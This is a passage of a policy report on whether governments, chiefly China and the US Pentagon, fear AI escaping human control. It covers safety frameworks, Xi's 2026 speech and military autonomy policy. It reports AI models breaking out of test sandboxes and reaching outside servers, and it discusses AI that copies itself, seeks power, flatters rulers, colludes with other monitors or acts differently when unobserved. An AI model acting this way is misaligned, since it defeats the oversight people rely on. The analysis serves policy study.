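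The political scientist Michael Horowitz describes the same attraction in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He writes that handing parts of military decision-making to algorithms appeals to autocracies because they don't trust their people. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* contrasts American soldiers, who learn that they can refuse unlawful orders, with autonomous weapons, which will kill whomever their programmers choose.

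Roff's case is openly hypothetical, and governments have so far automated mostly surveillance. Harari says that the Securitate, communist Romania's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height and still couldn't follow everyone all the time. He contrasts it with Iran, where cameras with facial recognition identify women driving without a hijab and the authorities punish them, for example by confiscating the car. This is evidence that an autocracy will use AI to do what police officers used to do, but it doesn't show that the same government would let AI decide whether to use force.

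If a ruler did go that far, he would depend on AI instead of soldiers. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *AI-enabled coups*, a paper on how a small group could use AI to seize power. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could no longer easily use people to control it. The same applies to a sitting ruler who has replaced his army. In removing the soldiers who might depose him, he would also lose the people who could surround a data centre and cut the power.

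A ruler could also try to coup-proof his AI systems by buying from several developers and having each system monitor the others. That helps if the systems' faults are independent, but fails if they share a fault because their developers used similar methods, or if they learn to cooperate. The ruler would also need someone he trusted to tell him which of these was happening.

### What the ruler gets to hear

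*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that autocracies are bad at learning about their own mistakes. In a democracy, votes, protests, opposition parties and a free press provide much of the evidence about whether policies worked, though that evidence is very noisy. An autocrat has suppressed most of these sources, partly because they threaten him, and relies on numbers instead.

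Officials then produce the numbers the ruler wants. For decades China's leaders judged local officials largely by economic growth, and the officials often manipulated the statistics or chased quick growth while debt and pollution built up. In Xi's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the figures. Some of those villagers fell back into poverty, and Xi later questioned whether uniform numerical targets were the right approach.

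Farrell and colleagues expect that rulers who use machine learning to get around dishonest officials will end up even less well informed. A leader's ideology influences what the system looks for and how people interpret its results, so the data tend to confirm what he already believes. For example, if police use past arrest records to train a system to find dissidents, it will point them towards the groups they already suspect. If censors use AI to delete complaints more efficiently, the leadership loses one of its few warnings that a policy is failing.

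Their examples of distorted figures involve human officials, and their essay appeared in 2022, before AI agents were widely used, so it is more a well-reasoned prediction about AI than a finding. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues also dispute the assumption that AI gives autocracies a lopsided advantage.

The same weakness would affect what a ruler knows about AI. A laboratory director who has promised results has little reason to report that a model deceived its testers, and officials have concealed accidents with other technologies. Suppose the ruler in the earlier calculation hears that going fast carries a 3% chance of losing control, when the true figure is 7%. He will go fast if he thinks a rival's win has more than a 5% chance of bringing him down. If he knew the true figure, that threshold would be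 23%.

An obedient AI could also flatter a ruler. If it learned to produce reports that pleased him, he might approve its every recommendation while understanding less and less of what his government was doing. This would be passive loss of control, since no system would have resisted him. He could end up much like Harari's puppet ruler without any plot by the AI.

### Fear of disobedient AI, and the democratic case

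A ruler who wants to stay in power may fear AI that disobeys him and be eager for AI that obeys, so both sides of this debate can be right about him. A ruler who fears only disobedience will fund tests, shutdown mechanisms and research into making AI do as it is told, and then use the results as widely as he can, whereas one who feared AI in general would keep it out of his army and police. Spending on control would be real evidence that a ruler worries about losing it. But it wouldn't show that he was willing to go without a powerful system, and each success would give him a reason to rely on AI more.

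Democratic leaders have some of the same motive. At Web Summit, Tegmark said that the United States also wants to keep its power and that both governments will want to stop their own companies from losing control of AGI. An elected leader has less to lose personally, because she expects to leave office within a few years anyway and will usually receive a pension, whereas a fallen dictator may go to prison. But more people in a democracy share the motive, since legislators, judges and governors would all lose power to an AI that nobody controlled, and they can object in public without risking arrest. Whether this leads to more caution depends on whether they know enough to object in time.

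Democracies also want to replace people with machines, but for a different reason. Horowitz writes that AI can reduce the burden of war on a democracy's population and the risk to its soldiers. War on the Rocks notes a political effect as well, since voters are unlikely to protest to bring machines home. Leaders in democracies can also place too much trust in what they see on a screen. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 interview with Horowitz, generals who over-trust their dashboards stand out as a greater risk than killer drones.

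Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used for surveillance, policing or targeting in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary significantly with the type of government, but found them in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. One such feature was that the people using a system failed to follow its rules for human oversight, so there was little oversight in practice. Six cases, chosen partly because enough public information about them existed in English, can't show how common such failures are, but they do show that elections alone don't prevent them.

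Democracies also have a reason to be wary of perfectly obedient AI. If machines that carried out a president's every order replaced human soldiers, the public would lose the protection of people who can refuse unlawful orders, even though the president would still control the AI.

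## What has the Chinese government said and done about AI escaping control?

China is probably the best available test of whether an authoritarian government fears AI it can't control, because its officials have published a lot on the subject. Since September 2024, they and the Communist Party's writers have described AI escaping human control in increasingly specific terms and authoritative publications. Most of these texts offer advice or arguments. They have led to few requirements for developers so far, and none calls for slower development.

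These statements vary in authority. A framework from a standards body is advisory, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. A speech by Xi Jinping isn't law either, but officials treat it as the position to follow. *Speed Up Building a Safe and Controllable System for AI Development* (Zhang Hongshi, 2026), an essay in the Party newspaper People's Daily, calls Xi's remarks on AI "fundamental guidance".

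### The two safety frameworks

The first explicit scenario of AI escaping control appeared in the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. Self-awareness is the only part of this scenario that isn't necessary for the danger, since an AI that spreads across the world's servers is just as hard to stop without it.

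Version 2.0, which followed in September 2025, added that the scenario could begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in an AI's intelligence, after which it might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Such a leap would make regulation harder, because tests done beforehand might reveal little about the system afterwards. The first version had described loss of control as a possible future risk. Version 2.0 also made preventing it an aim of governance, under the new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

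According to Sheehan and Singer, an appendix to the framework recommends a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures would help with an agent that misbehaves on its operator's own computers, but would do much less against the AI in the framework's scenario, which has already copied itself somewhere else.

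Two bodies under CAC released version 2.0 of the framework: TC260, which writes many of China's technical AI standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. Universities, research laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The framework isn't binding, and loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks it covers. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the US standards agency's voluntary risk framework, but expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards within four months of version 1.0. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard that would grade AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely. But the standards that had taken effect by October 2025 dealt with labelling AI-generated content.

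Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience was Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. China released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, and at the UN General Assembly a week later it presented a different initiative, about spreading AI through the economy. The framework was also meant for foreign readers to some extent, since both versions came with an official English translation and version 2.0 describes the first as a way to carry out China's global AI initiative. But because its main audience was domestic, the framework is better evidence of what Chinese experts believe than a speech to foreign delegates, which may be mostly diplomacy.

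An expert commentary later posted on CAC's website described the new principle as a guard against loss-of-control risks to human survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose", according to The Straits Times. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing wrote in a Chinese-language explainer that the discussion of extreme risks was one of the most important updates in version 2.0. CAC presumably wouldn't publish an expert's interpretation that it thought absurd, but such an interpretation isn't an order from the regulator.

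### Guidelines for AI agents

On 8 May 2026, CAC issued guidelines for AI agents together with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. *Cyberspace Industry Weekly* (2026), a digest from a Chinese national research centre for industrial cybersecurity, gives their title as "implementation opinions" on the regulated use and innovative development of agents.

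According to The Straits Times, the guidelines call on developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities.

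This is also human control over AI, but on a smaller scale than in the frameworks. An agent that deletes the wrong database is out of control operationally, but its owner can still switch it off and restore a backup. The ability to block an agent would also be useful in the more serious cases in the frameworks. But a duty to "improve" that ability sets no minimum standard for companies, and implementation opinions are policy documents that normally carry no penalties of their own. Two of the three issuers are also responsible for economic growth and industry. In the same week, Chinese media reported that a state investment fund might lead a funding round for DeepSeek.

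### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which was also an international meeting on AI governance. In the official English version of the speech (Xi 2026, *Full text*), he calls for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and "always under human control". He lists the same means, such as laws and early warning, as in his 2025 speech to the Politburo.

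Xi (2026) uses the word *shikong* (loss of control) near the end of the Chinese text of *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance*. He says that the faster AI advances, the more firmly it must keep to a beneficial direction, the more precisely governments must judge how much to regulate, and the more promptly they must improve measures to prevent loss of control. He doesn't describe what loss of control would look like or mention AI deceiving its developers or pursuing its own goals, so Rebecca Arcesati's doubt that he was thinking of alignment is reasonable. But "always under human control" can't easily mean censorship or independence from foreign chips, so the phrase is much clearer than most earlier uses of *kekong* (controllable) by senior leaders.

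Xi also has other kinds of control in mind. He says AI should not erode the uniqueness of countries' cultures, and he objects to "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Chinese officials usually criticise American export controls.

He announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, AI application centres for six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of these commitments funds research on controlling AI. He also encouraged open-source AI, which makes a dangerous model harder to recall, and said that AI should gallop "with both speed and stability". Two days later, Xinhua's *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Controllability* (2026) said that keeping AI controllable was not meant to shackle its development.

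OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated cybersecurity test that month, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in search of material about the test. In *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, an article on the website of the Party journal Qiushi, Zhong Yan (2026) uses the incident to explain misalignment, and retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the planet into them. Zhong writes that an AI needs no malice to get out of control, because it can combine hundreds of small steps into a route its designers never imagined.

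This describes the problem better than anything in Xi's speech. Zhong then blames the incident on America's market-led approach, criticises European regulation for holding back innovation, and says that refusing to develop or use AI is certainly not the answer. Zhong comes closest to asking for restraint in one line, telling the world's leading AI companies to do their research prudently and install guardrails.

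A Chinese case soon contradicted the explanation that blames American markets. In August, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had already released the model openly in late July.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, who heads China's main civilian intelligence service as Minister of State Security, published a long article on AI in the magazine China Cyberspace on 13 September 2026. According to Caixin's *State Security Minister Chen Yixin Writes on AI Governance* (2026), its title is a call to build a strong security barrier for AI and promote its healthy and orderly development. If the people who protect the regime are afraid of AI that disobeys, one would expect Chen to say so here.

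The financial site JRJ's *China's Minister of State Security: AI Development Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges* (2026) reproduces his list:

1. Political security. More than 500 million people in China use AI products. Hostile forces can use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours, which threatens the political system and its ideology.
2. Cyberattacks. American models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much cheaper to attack critical infrastructure.
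3. Espionage. Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and careless Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign products.
4. Technological monopoly. Certain countries use blacklists and export controls to keep others behind.
5. Social order. Opaque algorithms can amplify prejudice, automated decisions make it unclear who is responsible, and the law lags behind.
6. War. Whoever has the better algorithms for sensing, judging and striking will hold the initiative.

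None of the six risks on the list is AI escaping human control. In most of them, the danger is other people using AI. Chen mentions open-source agents under espionage, but his worry is that outsiders could take control of them remotely. The fifth risk comes closest, but it is at most passive loss of control.

Commentators mostly read the article as a defence of the Party's power. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"), contrasts American company leaders, who were calling for a slowdown that month, with a Chinese leadership that worries mainly about keeping political power. David Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, which introduces an English translation, highlights the threat of cheap, human-sounding propaganda to the Party's leadership. Someone who read only the headline of China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control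 system* (2026) could easily get a different impression.

Chen's list supports their reading, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the leadership because his ministry is responsible for catching spies and subversives. A Western counter-intelligence chief might well produce a similar list. However, Chen was writing eight weeks after Xi's speech and, as Puel notes, repeats phrases from it, so he could have added loss of control as a seventh risk but did not.

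The article also bears on Max Tegmark's argument that rulers will hold back from AI to stay in power. Chen fears AI in the hands of enemies, and the obvious response is more Chinese AI. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI the main arena of global technological competition, with innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement". In April, he had already described military AI as a front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). In the worked example, Chen's six risks would greatly raise $E$, how bad it is if a rival wins, but barely change $D$, how bad it is to lose control.

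### Qiushi and the intelligence explosion

Two months later, the Party's leading theoretical journal, Qiushi, printed the strongest warning so far in its 16 November issue. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan warns that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, it might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that this could pose a major risk to human survival.

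That is very close to what Western safety researchers mean by loss of control through misalignment. In 2024, the first framework had said only that it could not be ruled out. Qing Yuan's article carries no official title and is less authoritative than a speech by Xi, but such an alarming claim is unlikely to appear in Qiushi by accident. The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November, in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

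However, the warning is only one sentence long. It follows passages on deepfakes of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It leads to the conclusion that no country can manage such risks alone. Much of the rest is about developing countries' lack of computing power and about "individual countries" that impose export controls.

The proposed remedies fall short of the warning. Qiushi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (2026), which appeared on the website the same day, recommends red lines, without specifying them, and "reasonable room" for industry to experiment. Because rival blocs won't agree on much soon, it suggests that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This approach is sensible if diplomats have plenty of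 time, but an intelligence explosion might not leave them enough.

Zhang's essay of 1 December is more practical. It names loss of control of AI systems as a risk and proposes close monitoring, audit trails and human backup for high-risk systems. It also proposes better detection of abnormal behaviour and safety requirements at every stage from development to retirement. High-risk applications would have to meet legal conditions to enter the market. But Zhang heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial institute, and can only recommend these measures.

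### What developers have to do

China does have binding AI rules, which companies take seriously. The table sets the main ones beside the texts on agents.

| Text | Force | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) | Binding | Register algorithms, let users turn off personalisation, promote "positive energy" |
| Rules on deepfakes (2023) | Binding | Label AI-generated content and check users' real names |
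| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Meet requirements on training data and output |
| Interim measures on human-like AI services (July 2026) | Binding | Follow rules for AI that interacts as a person would |
| Guidelines for AI agents (May 2026) | Policy guidance | Improve the ability to detect, block and recover from bad behaviour |
| National standard on agent safety (planned in July 2026) | Binding once in force | Meet basic safety requirements |

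None of the rules in force requires developers to show that a model won't evade its operators. Sheehan and Singer found that the rules' main purpose has been to control political content.

Where regulators have been able to enforce their rules, they have followed the same priorities. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that the rules on algorithms pushed platforms to add an off switch for personalised recommendations and created a mandatory register of algorithms, but that many provisions were too vague to enforce, including the one about positive energy. The register gave regulators practice in getting technical information from companies, and they could use the same process to ask about tests for deception or self-copying.

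The planned standard on agents is the most likely place for a binding duty about loss of control. The national standards administration ordered work on it to begin in July 2026, according to *Cyberspace Industry Weekly* (2026), which calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent safety. Its effect on loss of control will depend on its requirements. For example, a standard that only required developers to protect users' passwords would improve agent safety but do little about agents that resist shutdown.

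China may also pass a general AI law. On 31 July, the NDRC's spokesman said China would speed up the law's passage while keeping a "dynamic balance" between development and safety. In August, a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting only that China was accelerating research into such legislation, which sounds like an earlier stage. Xinhua notes that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law has brought AI within that law's scope.

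Outside safety checks on AI in China remain mostly optional. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to hire third parties to assess safety and provide for outside researchers to test open models. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, and the British and American ones test frontier models. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) finds that the association's main job is to represent China abroad. The association also advises the government, but didn't appear to be set up to test models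 itself.

The association is a coalition of existing institutions with Tsinghua University at its centre. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Some of its members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Members' tests range from checking whether a model harms China's image to checking whether it can help someone make dangerous chemicals, and it is sometimes unclear how good the tests are.

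Singer and colleagues believe many of the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, and had been for years before the association existed. They are less sure about the state, whose backing probably comes mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions. A loose network lets the Party join those discussions without imposing requirements on Chinese developers. One surprising member is an institute for industrial development under the industry ministry, which may be there to balance the people concerned with safety.

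They suggested that the World AI Conference of July 2025 would give an early indication of the association's influence, because observers could see how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Xi's speech a year later was a good sign that top leaders took it seriously. The closest thing to a concrete commitment is the planned agent standard, and there's no public evidence that the association was behind it.

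### Control and growth take turns

China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong, and have gone back and forth several times since 2017. According to Singer and Sheehan, the state of the economy also influences these shifts.

From 2017 to early 2020, China's leaders wanted to catch up with the United States. They published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, invested heavily and regulated very little. By 2020, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party thought China had caught up. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, and the government cracked down on technology companies, fining Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and wrote its first rules on algorithms.

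Then ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that China was behind in AI after all. American chip controls had just taken effect, China's economy grew only about 3% that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June. In April 2023, the CAC still proposed requiring developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and output, which was effectively impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version that July was much softer.

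DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored the leaders' confidence, but the economy was still weak. Singer and Sheehan say this was the first time since 2017 that confidence and the economy had moved in opposite directions, so the pattern no longer gives a clear prediction.

The controls in this cycle are mostly political. Statements about AI escaping human control haven't followed the cycle. The first framework came out in September 2024, when the government felt China was behind and was loosening its rules, and the warnings have grown stronger since. Perhaps this is because warnings place no burden on AI companies, so the government can issue them even when the economy needs those companies. If a binding duty on loss of control would slow developers down, the cycle suggests that China will impose one only when it feels secure about its technology and can accept the slowdown.

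It is hard to say how secure the Chinese government feels now. At the July press conference, the NDRC's spokesman boasted that people had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. A month earlier, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote in *The Stronger AI Gets, What Do We Need More?*, published in another Party journal, Red Flag Manuscripts, that China was used to "follower-style innovation", still lacked its own advanced training chips and was often in the awkward position of catching up.

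### Real concern, diplomacy or confidence

The main reason to think the government's concern is real is that official attention to the idea has grown. Within about two years, it spread from a technical framework to ministry guidelines, a speech by Xi and the Party's main theoretical journal. The descriptions also became more specific, and much of the discussion was meant for domestic readers. The Straits Times concludes that the authorities consider the possibility serious enough to plan for. Sheehan and Singer thought in 2025 that Beijing might be starting to give real weight to what had been mostly symbolic talk, although it still put development ahead of risk in both words and practice.

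A more cynical reading is that the warnings are easy diplomacy for a country that is behind in AI. Warnings about frontier models embarrass the American companies that lead the field, and calls for global governance give China a bigger say. This reading fits the articles that blame American policy, and it fits Xi's speech to foreign delegates fairly well. It explains the frameworks less well, since their main audience was domestic. If China only wanted the leading companies to slow down, it might also have welcomed Anthropic's proposal in September to slow AI development, but the state newspaper Global Times attacked the proposal as a Cold War tactic.

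Officials may also believe that the risk is real but manageable. Yang describes AI as a production tool without consciousness or values of its own, and warns that fear of machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement. The paperclip story in Zhong's article is a good answer to this, because the AI in it destroys the world without having any feelings about people. But many of the more cautious texts also assume that the right standards, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms will let China develop AI quickly and stay in control, which Sheehan and Singer describe as wanting to have one's cake and eat it.

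This third reading fits the evidence best. It explains how officials can sincerely warn about human survival and encourage faster development in the same speech. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a government that thinks it can manage the risk will develop AI quickly even if it believes that losing control would be a catastrophe. Better evidence of concern would be a Chinese regulator holding back a useful domestic model because its developer couldn't show that people would be able to stop it, but no such case is publicly known.

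## Do militaries accept more risk in order to move faster?

Militaries have reason both to demand control over AI and to give some of it up for speed. They need obedience more than most organisations do. A drone that attacks its own side or keeps flying after a ceasefire is worse than no drone, and the officer who launched it has to answer for the result. But waiting for permission slows a machine down, and a commander who takes an hour over a decision that the enemy makes in a minute may lose the battle even if the decision is better.

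Jamming can also lead a military that values control to give some of it up. An operator can supervise a drone only over a working link, so the more the enemy jams that link, the more the drone has to decide for itself. When Ukraine used quadcopter drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens. But each drone could adjust its flight path, identify targets and detonate after losing the signal, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly select and attack a target without an operator.

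The people who field these weapons sometimes limit what they can do without a human. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but the American company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. Just Security notes that policies like this often result from technical limits, such as vulnerability to hacking and unexpected interactions with the environment. If so, the restraint may end once engineers fix those problems.

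### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest publicly known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary on the 2012 version from the think tank CSIS.

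The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself, while a person watches and can intervene.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention.

All of them must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security explains that this requires the people who authorise and operate the weapon to follow the laws of war, safety rules and military doctrine, but not to control it constantly. Nobody has formally defined "appropriate", and in 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander could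 presumably meet the standard by carefully choosing the area, time and type of target before launch and then leaving the weapon alone.

The boundaries are also vague in practice. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or who is responsible if they hit something else.

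Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all have to agree. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in that group, and all three have to agree again. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast for people to handle don't need this review, and neither do cyber weapons.

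The 2023 revision made the process clearer but not much stricter. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, and asked the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers.

Even so, according to Just Security, a natural reading of the policy is that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. The military may be giving up an advantage to keep control, which would be strong evidence of concern, or the weapons may not work well enough yet.

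None of this was written with general-purpose models in mind. The 2012 version used "loss of control" to mean losing control of a weapon "to unauthorized parties", such as hackers. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. It is also unclear whether the directive covers software that recommends targets or plans an operation while people fire the weapons. The US military had already used AI this way in its war with Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

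### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. His memo, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), describes military AI as a race and sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI |
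| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster and better simulations using AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff, at all classification levels |
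| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Develop a method for building and deploying AI agents quickly |

Agent Network, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents probably matter more for loss of control than Swarm Forge, although Swarm Forge sounds the most alarming. A malfunctioning drone swarm may kill people nearby, but it can only operate until its batteries run out. The other three projects connect general-purpose models to military networks, and some of those models will act as agents.

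Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. A developer will have tested a model before releasing it, but not on the military's networks with military permissions. The Pentagon would have to do that testing in under a month for every new model. That might be enough time to test for crashes, but it would be much harder to find out whether a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

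The memo also tells officials to eliminate "blockers", including "test and evaluation and certification", and to weigh risk trade-offs as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Read literally, that includes Directive 3000.09, which is policy, not law. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the board and is also one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before its development, so the same person is responsible for both checking these projects and removing obstacles to them.

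### What "imperfect alignment" means

The best-known line in the memo is "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It probably means something more mundane than it would suggest to a safety researcher, who might read it as an admission that the Pentagon will deploy AI that doesn't do what people intend.

Hegseth doesn't define alignment, but he most likely meant that a project should go ahead before every office agrees with it. Elsewhere in the memo, he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for agreement with policy, once with the White House's AI Action Plan and once with the memo itself. The line appears under the heading "Speed Wins", in a paragraph about how quickly the department adopts new technology. Hegseth also used a version of it in a speech at SpaceX that month. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report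 shows* (2026) quotes the speech, in which he complained about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" before saying that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment.

One ambiguous word, "alignment", is poor evidence that the Pentagon has considered misaligned AI and decided to accept it. The technical reading is possible, since the memo is about AI models and its drafters may well have known what the word means to AI developers.

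The two readings overlap in practice, because some of the offices whose agreement takes months are the ones that test and certify systems. If the department stops waiting for them, it will be more likely to deploy a misaligned model without deciding to. Hegseth doesn't estimate either risk, so in the terms of the worked example, he has assumed that a rival's win would be bad enough to justify moving faster.

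### What the strategy leaves out

The Pentagon's first AI strategy, from Trump's first term, made leadership in military ethics and AI safety one of its five main areas of work. In 2020, the department adopted the principle that its AI should be "governable", meaning that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. This is close to what this report means by human control over AI.

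The public text of the January 2026 strategy does not mention this principle, Directive 3000.09, or human judgment over the use of force. It mentions "Responsible AI" only to redefine it. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth calls for models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. Anthropic and the Pentagon were openly disputing such limits by February. The strategy has a classified annex that may cover the missing subjects, and leaving a directive out of a memo doesn't repeal it. But the public memo tells officials that their superiors will measure their speed every month, and it includes no comparable measure of control.

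### Who does the checking

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials in charge of ten military AI projects and published the results in October 2026. NPR reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The survey covered only a small share of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring is still a bad sign.

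The division that helps teach staff about these tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026, it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO that it should deal with the shortage but had not done so by late October.

The Pentagon also wants to spend less on testing weapons in general. Its latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office tests many weapons that have nothing to do with AI, so the cut doesn't show what the Pentagon thinks about AI safety in particular. But spending is better evidence than speeches, and this request suggests the Pentagon is willing to accept more risk.

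The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, a year after Hegseth announced the plan. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces rapidly and in large numbers. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the project's leaders wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

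Moving this fast doesn't have to reduce control. One headquarters could enforce a single standard for shutting drones down, which would be difficult with a dozen separate programmes. Whether it does will depend on who runs it and what Congress asks for.

### Officials who ask for control

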